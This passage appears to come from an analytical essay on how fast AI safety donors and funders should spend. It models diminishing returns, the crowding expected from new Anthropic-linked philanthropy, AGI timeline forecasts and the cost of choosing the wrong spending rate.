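A small donor can treat everyone else's spending as fixed, which makes the problem easy again. Suppose the value of a year's spending on AI safety is the logarithm of X, the total from all funders. One more dollar then adds about 1/X, so if the total doubles, an extra dollar does half as much good.

Now suppose the donor waits a year. Each dollar becomes G dollars, everyone's spending grows by a factor of N, and there is a probability q that AGI arrives first. Compared with a dollar given today, a dollar held back does this much good:

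G × (1 − q) / N

Waiting is better only if the growth factor of the donor's investments, times the chance that AGI does not arrive, divided by the growth factor of total spending, is above 1. For example, if investments double, total spending grows 1.6-fold and there is a 16% chance of AGI within the year, the result is 2 × 0.84 / 1.6 = 1.05, so the donor gains about 5% by waiting. The table keeps the 16% chance and varies the other two numbers.

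| Investment return over the year | Total spending grows 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold | 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

The 5% gain disappears if total spending grows 1.7-fold, and the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give roughly three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The 5% figure also assumes logarithmic value, which corresponds to a returns exponent η close to zero and makes crowding as severe as it can be in these models. For higher η, N^(1−η) replaces N, and at η = 0.3 the gain is 21%.

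The rule doesn't work for Coefficient Giving because it supplies more than half of the total. If it held back a large part of its budget, X would fall and the remaining grants would become more valuable.

### Giving before the new donors arrive

In December 2025, Kaufman considered drawing on his savings to give before Anthropic's staff could. He imagined a charity that would receive $1 million from others this year and $10 million next year. If he had $200,000 and gave half this year, the other half would increase the charity's funding by 9% if he gave it this year too, but by only 1% if he gave it next year. Under the logarithmic rule, that second $100,000 would have to grow about ninefold in a year to do as much good.

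Kaufman said in a comment that his argument was more about smooth funding than about the falling value of an extra dollar. A charity can use $1.2 million followed by $10 million better than $1.1 million followed by $10.1 million, because programmes take time to grow. He wished he had given more to the careers charity 80,000 Hours before Coefficient Giving began to fund it.

One commenter gave a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list its shares. Another warned that people who become rich often find reasons to keep money they had meant to give away. A third objection, the closest to Trammell's game, was that large funders could also see the new money coming and should already have moved their spending forward until a dollar did about as much good in one year as in the next. If they had, a small donor would gain little by spending sooner.

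Large funders seem to be reacting. Berger said that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. But Manifund's figures suggest that Coefficient Giving hadn't fully smoothed its spending. Under the logarithmic rule, if total giving has tripled, a donor who waited from 2025 to 2026 and earned an ordinary 5% return can now do only about a third as much good per dollar. Anthropic shareholders may have done better by waiting. Kaufman mentioned a possible valuation of $300 billion, and the company listed at about $1.5 trillion, a fivefold rise, though new shares dilute the gain for existing shareholders.

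The listing happened on 19 November 2026, earlier than the June 2027 date Kaufman had taken from a prediction market. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of giving, which will become available at different times.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at the price on 23 November | No timetable announced |
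| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $23 billion plus $53 billion at $95 a share | Sales restricted for up to 180 days |
| Co-founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the listing price | Sales restricted for up to 365 days, with some shares free after about 180 |

All of these values change with the share price. A month before the listing, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) valued the founders' pledge at $79 billion using the latest private price. The founders can also revoke the pledge, and they haven't decided when or to whom they will give. The Public Benefit Fund may distribute money directly to people affected by AI, and shares that employees put in donor-advised funds can stay there indefinitely.

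Donors with cash therefore have at least the first months of 2027 to give before most of the new money can be donated. Donors whose shares are still restricted could also trade with donors who have cash. Someone who normally supports global health could give to AI safety now, in return for an Anthropic employee's promise to support global health later. Both would gain if the employee kept the promise.

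### How large might the jump be?

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models scenarios for the new money. It starts with the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation, then estimates how much of it they can sell, how much they will pay out each year and how much of that will go to AI safety, strictly defined. In the base case, yearly funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028 and stays roughly flat until 2035.

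Under the logarithmic rule, with the same 16% chance of AGI, a dollar held from 2027 to 2028 would have to grow 20-fold to make up for a jump that size. But the jump in total funding is smaller than in the model, because the model's $6.84 billion comes entirely from the two new sources, while Manifund's funders already expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. If the existing funders' giving stayed flat and the new money were added to it, counting the OpenAI Foundation only once, total funding would rise about 4.6-fold between 2026 and 2028. Even a dollar that doubled every year would then do about 38% less good in 2028 than in 2026.

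Chuzeville's model also limits how much the field can responsibly spend, to $0.92 billion in 2028. Unspent money builds up to about $20 billion over five years, and the field can't use a full year's funding until 2033. If that's right, the logarithmic rule overvalues late money, because another dollar in 2028 would only add to the unspent money. The spending limit looks doubtful, though, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to give $1 billion in 2026. Part of the difference may come from Chuzeville's narrower definition of AI safety. The model's starting figure for 2025 is $0.22 billion, less than half of Manifund's total.

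Chuzeville calls the model a scenario, not a forecast, and says it depends on private valuations, when people can sell their shares and how donors behave. The sudden jump comes from assuming that both large sources of money become available in 2028. The assumptions also determine who would control most of the money. Anthropic's founders supply 54% in the base case and 61% in the pessimistic case, while the OpenAI Foundation supplies 57% in the optimistic case.

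When deciding how fast to spend, a donor should use the growth in funding for the particular work they support, because new donors won't fund everything. A commenter on Kaufman's post doubted that the listing would help PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, but expected plenty of new money for research on how AI models work internally. According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Donors who support work that depends on such independence have less reason to hurry.

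### Do high returns help if everyone earns them?

The case for saving to buy AI labour relies partly on AI investments growing enormously. Manifund replied that future donors already own those investments. A donor with $1 billion might supply half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits for the money to grow tenfold, the $100 billion a year that others are preparing to give will also have grown tenfold. The donor's $10 billion will then be 1% of $1 trillion.

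The logarithmic rule makes the argument exact. Suppose everyone holds the same investments, and the share of their wealth that other donors give each year grows by a factor of L. Total giving then grows by N = G × L, and the value of waiting becomes

(1 − q) / L

The investment return cancels out. If other donors keep giving the same fraction of their wealth, waiting a year loses 16% of the dollar's value, whether AI shares double or rise tenfold. If they give a larger fraction once they can sell their shares, waiting loses more.

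In the earlier example, waiting gained 5% because investments doubled while spending grew only 1.6-fold. If everyone owned those investments, the share of their wealth that other donors gave would shrink by a fifth each year. They would be saving too, and their money would accumulate. A donor who also saved would need to spend before they did.

The $100 billion a year is probably too high for AI safety, because it matches the top of a range that Chuzeville cites for all the new philanthropy across all causes. But giving now is still better with the base case's figure of $6.84 billion. A dollar that had grown tenfold would then do only about 29% as much good as a dollar given today, even ignoring the chance that AGI comes first.

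This argument depends more on how quickly returns diminish than on the total amount of funding. At η = 0.3, if everyone's wealth and giving grow tenfold together, a dollar invested now and spent later does about twice as much good as a dollar spent today, before allowing for AGI. If donors could spend huge sums on AI labour with hardly any drop in value per dollar, as MacAskill hopes, other donors' wealth would matter little, and a funder's investment return would increase the good it does almost proportionally.

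### How much should everyone spend in total?

Crowding is a problem of timing, and it doesn't imply that the world is spending too much on AI safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, tackles the separate question of the right total. His model has one representative person who divides income y between consumption c and safety spending x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't, and the person chooses x to maximise

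u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

Here u(c) is the benefit of consumption, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of life after the period and β discounts it. If s is the share of income spent on safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of an average American's consumption. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%.

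For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% without any spending, that spending can remove at most half of it, and that spending a year's entire GDP would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year.

| Change to the assumptions | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
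| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| Risk comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Risk comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

When Jones drew the uncertain inputs at random ten million times, the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. In a third of the draws, the best share was zero, mostly because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These figures count only the lives of people alive today.

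The model can't produce a spending schedule. In it, the risk arrives at a known date, money earns no return, and a dollar spent in the first year counts the same as one spent in the last. A nearer date slightly raises the share of GDP spent each year but lowers total spending, from about 1.6 times annual GDP when the risk is ten years away to about 0.8 times when it is five.

One percent of US GDP is around $290 billion a year, more than 150 times what Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. When giving is such a small fraction of GDP, returns in Jones's model barely diminish. If yearly giving rose from $1.85 billion to $8.4 billion, the last dollar would still reduce the risk almost as much as the first. Under the logarithmic rule, the same increase would make an extra dollar 78% less valuable.

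Jones models what a whole economy could do with a decade to reorganise, while the logarithmic rule describes a small field that may struggle to find enough good people and projects. A donor supporting small research groups should therefore expect the new money to make their own less useful. A donor who can pay for things already sold on a large scale, such as computing power or security for data centres, has less reason to hurry.

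## How well are the inputs known, and what does an error cost?

Most of the numbers behind the published schedules are guesses from October 2022. Tristan Cook chose the inputs for the Cook–Corlouer model, some in about five minutes, and gave 90% confidence ranges for most of them. The table compares his values with figures from late 2026.

| Input | 2022 value | Cook's 90% range | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
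| Capital for AI safety | $4 billion | $1–15 billion | $40 billion to over $100 billion |
| Yearly spending | At most 3% of capital | not given | About $1.6 billion, or 1.6–4% of capital |
| Median date of AGI | 2040 | not given | From about 2029 to the late 2050s |
| Investment return | 20%, falling to 8.5% | 5–40%, falling to 3–15% | Claims from 5% to 100% |
| Returns exponent, research | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 | No measurement |
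| Returns exponent, influence | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 | No measurement |
| Discount rate | 2% | 0.5–5% | Still a guess |

### Capital and yearly spending

Cook and Corlouer estimated the capital by adding up the wealth of effective altruism's donors. They counted $8.2 billion from Dustin Moskovitz, $17 billion from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and $7.1 billion from everyone else. They assumed roughly 15% of this would go to AI safety, which comes to $4.8 billion, but used $4 billion. FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the same calculation gives $2.3 billion.

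The investment return also depended on Bankman-Fried's fortune. Cook and Corlouer set the starting return at 20% because the movement's wealth had grown from $10 billion in 2015 to $32.3 billion in mid-2022. They put this growth at 21% a year, though the figures give about 18%. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, growth was about 6% a year.

The 2026 estimates of capital depend mostly on one company, Anthropic. Stein-Perlman puts the total at over $100 billion. He guesses that the founders own 10% of Anthropic and will spend 17% of that on good AI safety work, and that staff own 24% and will spend 14% of that on such work. Outside investors own the other 66%, and he thinks about 5% of that belongs to AI safety donors, who will give away 70% of it well. This adds up to about 7% of the company, or roughly $105 billion at the listing price. He called these quick guesses and told readers not to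 defer to them. Another 2026 estimate is about $40 billion.

An error in estimating capital doesn't change the best spending *rate* in the constant-hazard formula, but it does in the Cook–Corlouer model, where a richer funder should spend faster. The largest fund Cook and Corlouer tested was $40 billion, which is now the low estimate of capital.

They based their figure for yearly spending on two funders. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was for AI risk, it spent at most 2.7% of that share. The same method gave at most 1.9% for FTX's foundation.

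Stein-Perlman estimates that donors will give AI safety nonprofits about $1.6 billion in 2026, including $1.2 billion from Coefficient Giving. That is more than ten times what the two funders were spending in 2022, but capital has grown so much that spending is still only 1.6–4% of it. The rate is low partly because many of the Anthropic shares can't be sold yet.

### Forecasts of AGI

The Metaculus forecast that Cook and Corlouer cited had a median of 2040. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 by early 2025, July 2032 in August 2025, and 8 November 2030 in the second half of 2026. The most recent forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. The median date is now much closer, but the forecast is no more precise relative to the time left. The upper quartile was about six times as far away as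 the lower one in 2022, and is about seven times as far away now.

Expert panels give much later dates. In a survey from April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will happen by 2050. Given the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century, the overall median is in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave the same 80% and a median of 2047.

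People who build AI or follow it full-time tend to give earlier dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years instead of three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). The earliest forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's group. In November, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

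80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews forecasts from five kinds of experts and finds none of them especially reliable. The forecasts also don't quite cover the date a spending model requires, which is when further safety research stops helping. That date could come before AI can do every office job, if AI research is automated first, or after, if people can still use the money during the intelligence explosion.

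### Nobody has measured diminishing returns

No published measurement of the returns exponent seems to exist for AI safety research or grantmaking. Cook and Corlouer chose their values partly by analogy with the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 20% of the effort produces 80% of the results. With an exponent of η, the best fifth of a year's spending produces 0.2^η of that year's progress, which is 62% at η = 0.3 and 79% at η = 0.15. They also thought the wide range of costs for gaining influence suggested a low exponent there. A community builder might cost $100,000 a year, while buying a stake in an AI company to influence it might cost $100 million.

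A funder could work backwards to estimate η by scoring its past grants and finding what share of the total value came from the best fifth of the money. If that share were half, η would be about 0.43. Cook and Corlouer suggested using journal citations, estimates of researchers' output, or readers' votes on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, but they didn't carry this out. Scores given in hindsight would probably make η look too low, because a funder can't pick out the best grants that well in advance.

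One informal guess from 2026 is that the opportunities still open to AI safety donors are several times worse than the average grant, and that doubling yearly giving would make them about half as good as they are now. The two parts of this guess imply different values of the exponent η. The last dollar does η times as much good as the average dollar, so the first part implies an η of perhaps 0.2 to 0.3. The second part implies an η close to zero.

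### The old formula with new inputs

As an illustration, the next table applies the constant-hazard formula to these forecasts, with η = 0.3 and a 2% discount rate. It treats each forecast as a median and Hassabis's range as 2.5 years.

| Forecast | Median | 8.5% return | 20% return | 50% return | 70% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | 31 years | 2% | no best plan | no best plan | no best plan |
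| Metaculus, October 2022 | 18 years | 5% | no best plan | no best plan | no best plan |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 7 years | 13% | 8% | no best plan | no best plan |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | 5 years | 19% | 14% | 1% | no best plan |
| Metaculus, late 2026 | 4 years | 24% | 19% | 6% | no best plan |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | 2.5 years | 39% | 34% | 21% | 12% |

At an 8.5% return, replacing the 2022 Metaculus forecast with the current one raises the best spending rate from 5% to 24% a year. The AI Futures Project's forecast would raise it further. If the chance of AGI stayed as high as that forecast implies for 2027, the funder should spend 43–75% of its money in the first year.

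With the 2022 median of 18 years to AGI, raising the discount rate from 0.5% to 5%, the two ends of Cook's range, more than triples the best spending rate, from 2.6% to 9%. With a four-year median, the same change raises it by only about a quarter, from 22% to 28%.

The current spending rate of 1.6–4% fits the expert panel's forecast and an ordinary investment return. Under the current Metaculus forecast, that rate would be right only if investments earned about 55–61% a year. But raising the rate to 24% would mean spending $10–24 billion in a year, 6 to 15 times what donors give now. The formula assumes that the field could absorb that increase, which is doubtful.

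### What does a wrong rate cost?

Suppose a funder spends a constant share k of its capital each year instead of the best share. Under a constant hazard, its expected research is proportional to

k^η / (h + d − ηr + ηk)

Dividing this by its value at the best rate gives the fraction of the possible research that the funder gets:

fraction = u^η / (1 − η + ηu)

Here u is the chosen rate divided by the best rate. The hazard, the return and the discount rate do not appear in the formula, so they affect the loss only by determining the best rate. At η = 0.3, spending at half the best rate loses 4% of expected research, and spending at twice the best rate loses 5%.

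For example, with a 10% hazard, a 5% return and no discounting, the best spending rate is 12%. The last column shows how much smaller a fund spent at that rate could be and still produce as much research.

| Spending rate | Expected research lost | Equivalent loss of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 22% | 57% |
| 3% | 15% | 42% |
| 5% | 7% | 21% |
| 12% | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 6% | 18% |
| 50% | 21% | 54% |

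Spending ten points below the optimal rate of 12% is much worse than spending ten points above it. A rate of 2% loses 22% of the research, while a rate of 22% loses only 4%.

The formula assumes linear success and constant spending, but it agrees surprisingly well with the Cook–Corlouer model. From their recommended rates alone, it predicts how much their best plan in each case improves on spending 4% a year. In eight of their nine cases, the prediction is within about eight percentage points of the published gain. In the medium case with a 2040 median, for example, the formula gives 11% and they report 14.9%. The exception is the hard case with a 2030 median, already the strangest result in their table, where the formula gives 41% and they report 12.3%.

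Cook and Corlouer's best plans usually gain 5–15% over spending only the investment returns. A funder that spends at a third or three times the best rate loses 10–13%, so an error in the inputs can easily cancel that gain. Kokotajlo wondered whether even a 35% gain was worth pursuing. Part of him thought it was "small potatoes", because effective altruists were probably making all sorts of mistakes that would be just as valuable to fix, but he leaned towards thinking the gain was large.

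He was probably right, at least about the larger gains. When returns diminish steeply, every percentage gain looks small, including the gain from having more money. At η = 0.3, producing 10% more research without changing the schedule takes 37% more money. A funder with $100 billion that spends at less than half the best rate, as in the 5% row, is as badly off as if it had lost $21 billion. Choosing better projects might well gain more, but a funder can do that and also correct its spending rate.

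The exponent η has not been measured, and the formula implies that measuring it would be most useful to funders who expect very high returns. With a four-year median and an 8.5% return, the best spending rate is 21% if η is 0.1 and 36% if η is 0.6. A funder that assumes η is 0.3 and spends 24% loses at most 2% in either case. At a 50% return, the best rate is 16% if η is 0.1, and no best plan exists if η is above 0.39.

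Getting the forecast or the return wrong loses more research. The next table shows how much research funders would lose by spending at each of four fixed rates under three sets of assumptions, again with η = 0.3 and a 2% discount rate.

| Spending rate | 4-year median, 8.5% return (best rate 24%) | 4-year median, 50% return (best rate 6%) | 31-year median, 8.5% return (best rate 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
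| 5% | 18% | 1% | 6% |
| 8% | 10% | 1% | 15% |
| 12% | 4% | 5% | 26% |
| 24% | 0% | 19% | 46% |

Spending 8% is reasonable for a funder that can't choose between these assumptions, and it is also the recommended rate until 2030 in Cook's simulation. A funder that gives the expert panel's forecast little weight should spend at a higher rate. Spending 12% loses no more than 5% under either set of assumptions when the median is four years.

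### How have forecasts gone wrong?

Over the 18 months to October 2026, AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and that AI experts were closer but also underestimated progress. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median estimate in a survey of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

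Forecasting was hard partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast one continued.

Some forecasts were too fast, though. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd reckons that what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. If the same correction applies to longer forecasts, which is far from certain, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years becomes two to nine. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, described a scenario with a very rapid takeoff. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. The Decoder reported that Metaculus's median date for a weaker form of general AI once moved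 from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. That date has passed, and the median is now September 2027.

The forecasting record counts against the expert panel's late dates but doesn't refute them. Most of the errors were in forecasts of benchmarks, mathematics and company revenue. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to do nearly all office work at a reasonable price.

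Even careful forecasters who update often can be surprised. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' timelines had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. By November, an outside estimate implied that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

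A funder that expects forecasts to keep moving earlier should plan for the earlier date now, because a forecast should already include any change that can be predicted. Todd's evidence supports moving the expert panel's dates somewhat earlier and company leaders' dates later by a smaller amount. The size of these corrections is a matter of judgement, because the record covers only 18 months.

A funder can spend at a badly wrong rate for a year and lose little if it then corrects the rate. Suppose it spends 2% for a year because it believes the expert panel, then learns that the four-year median is right and switches to 24%. It loses 5% of expected research, compared with 31% if it never switches. If it spends 24% for a year and then learns that the panel was right, it loses 4%, compared with 46% if it never switches.

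Small revisions to the forecast matter much less. When the Metaculus median moved from 2030 to 2032 and back, the best spending rate at an 8.5% return went from 19% to 13% and then to 24%. A funder that permanently ignored either move would lose only 1–3%, and would spare its grantees a sudden cut followed by a sudden expansion. Reviewing the rate once a year is probably enough, as long as the funder also acts on news that would double or halve the best rate.
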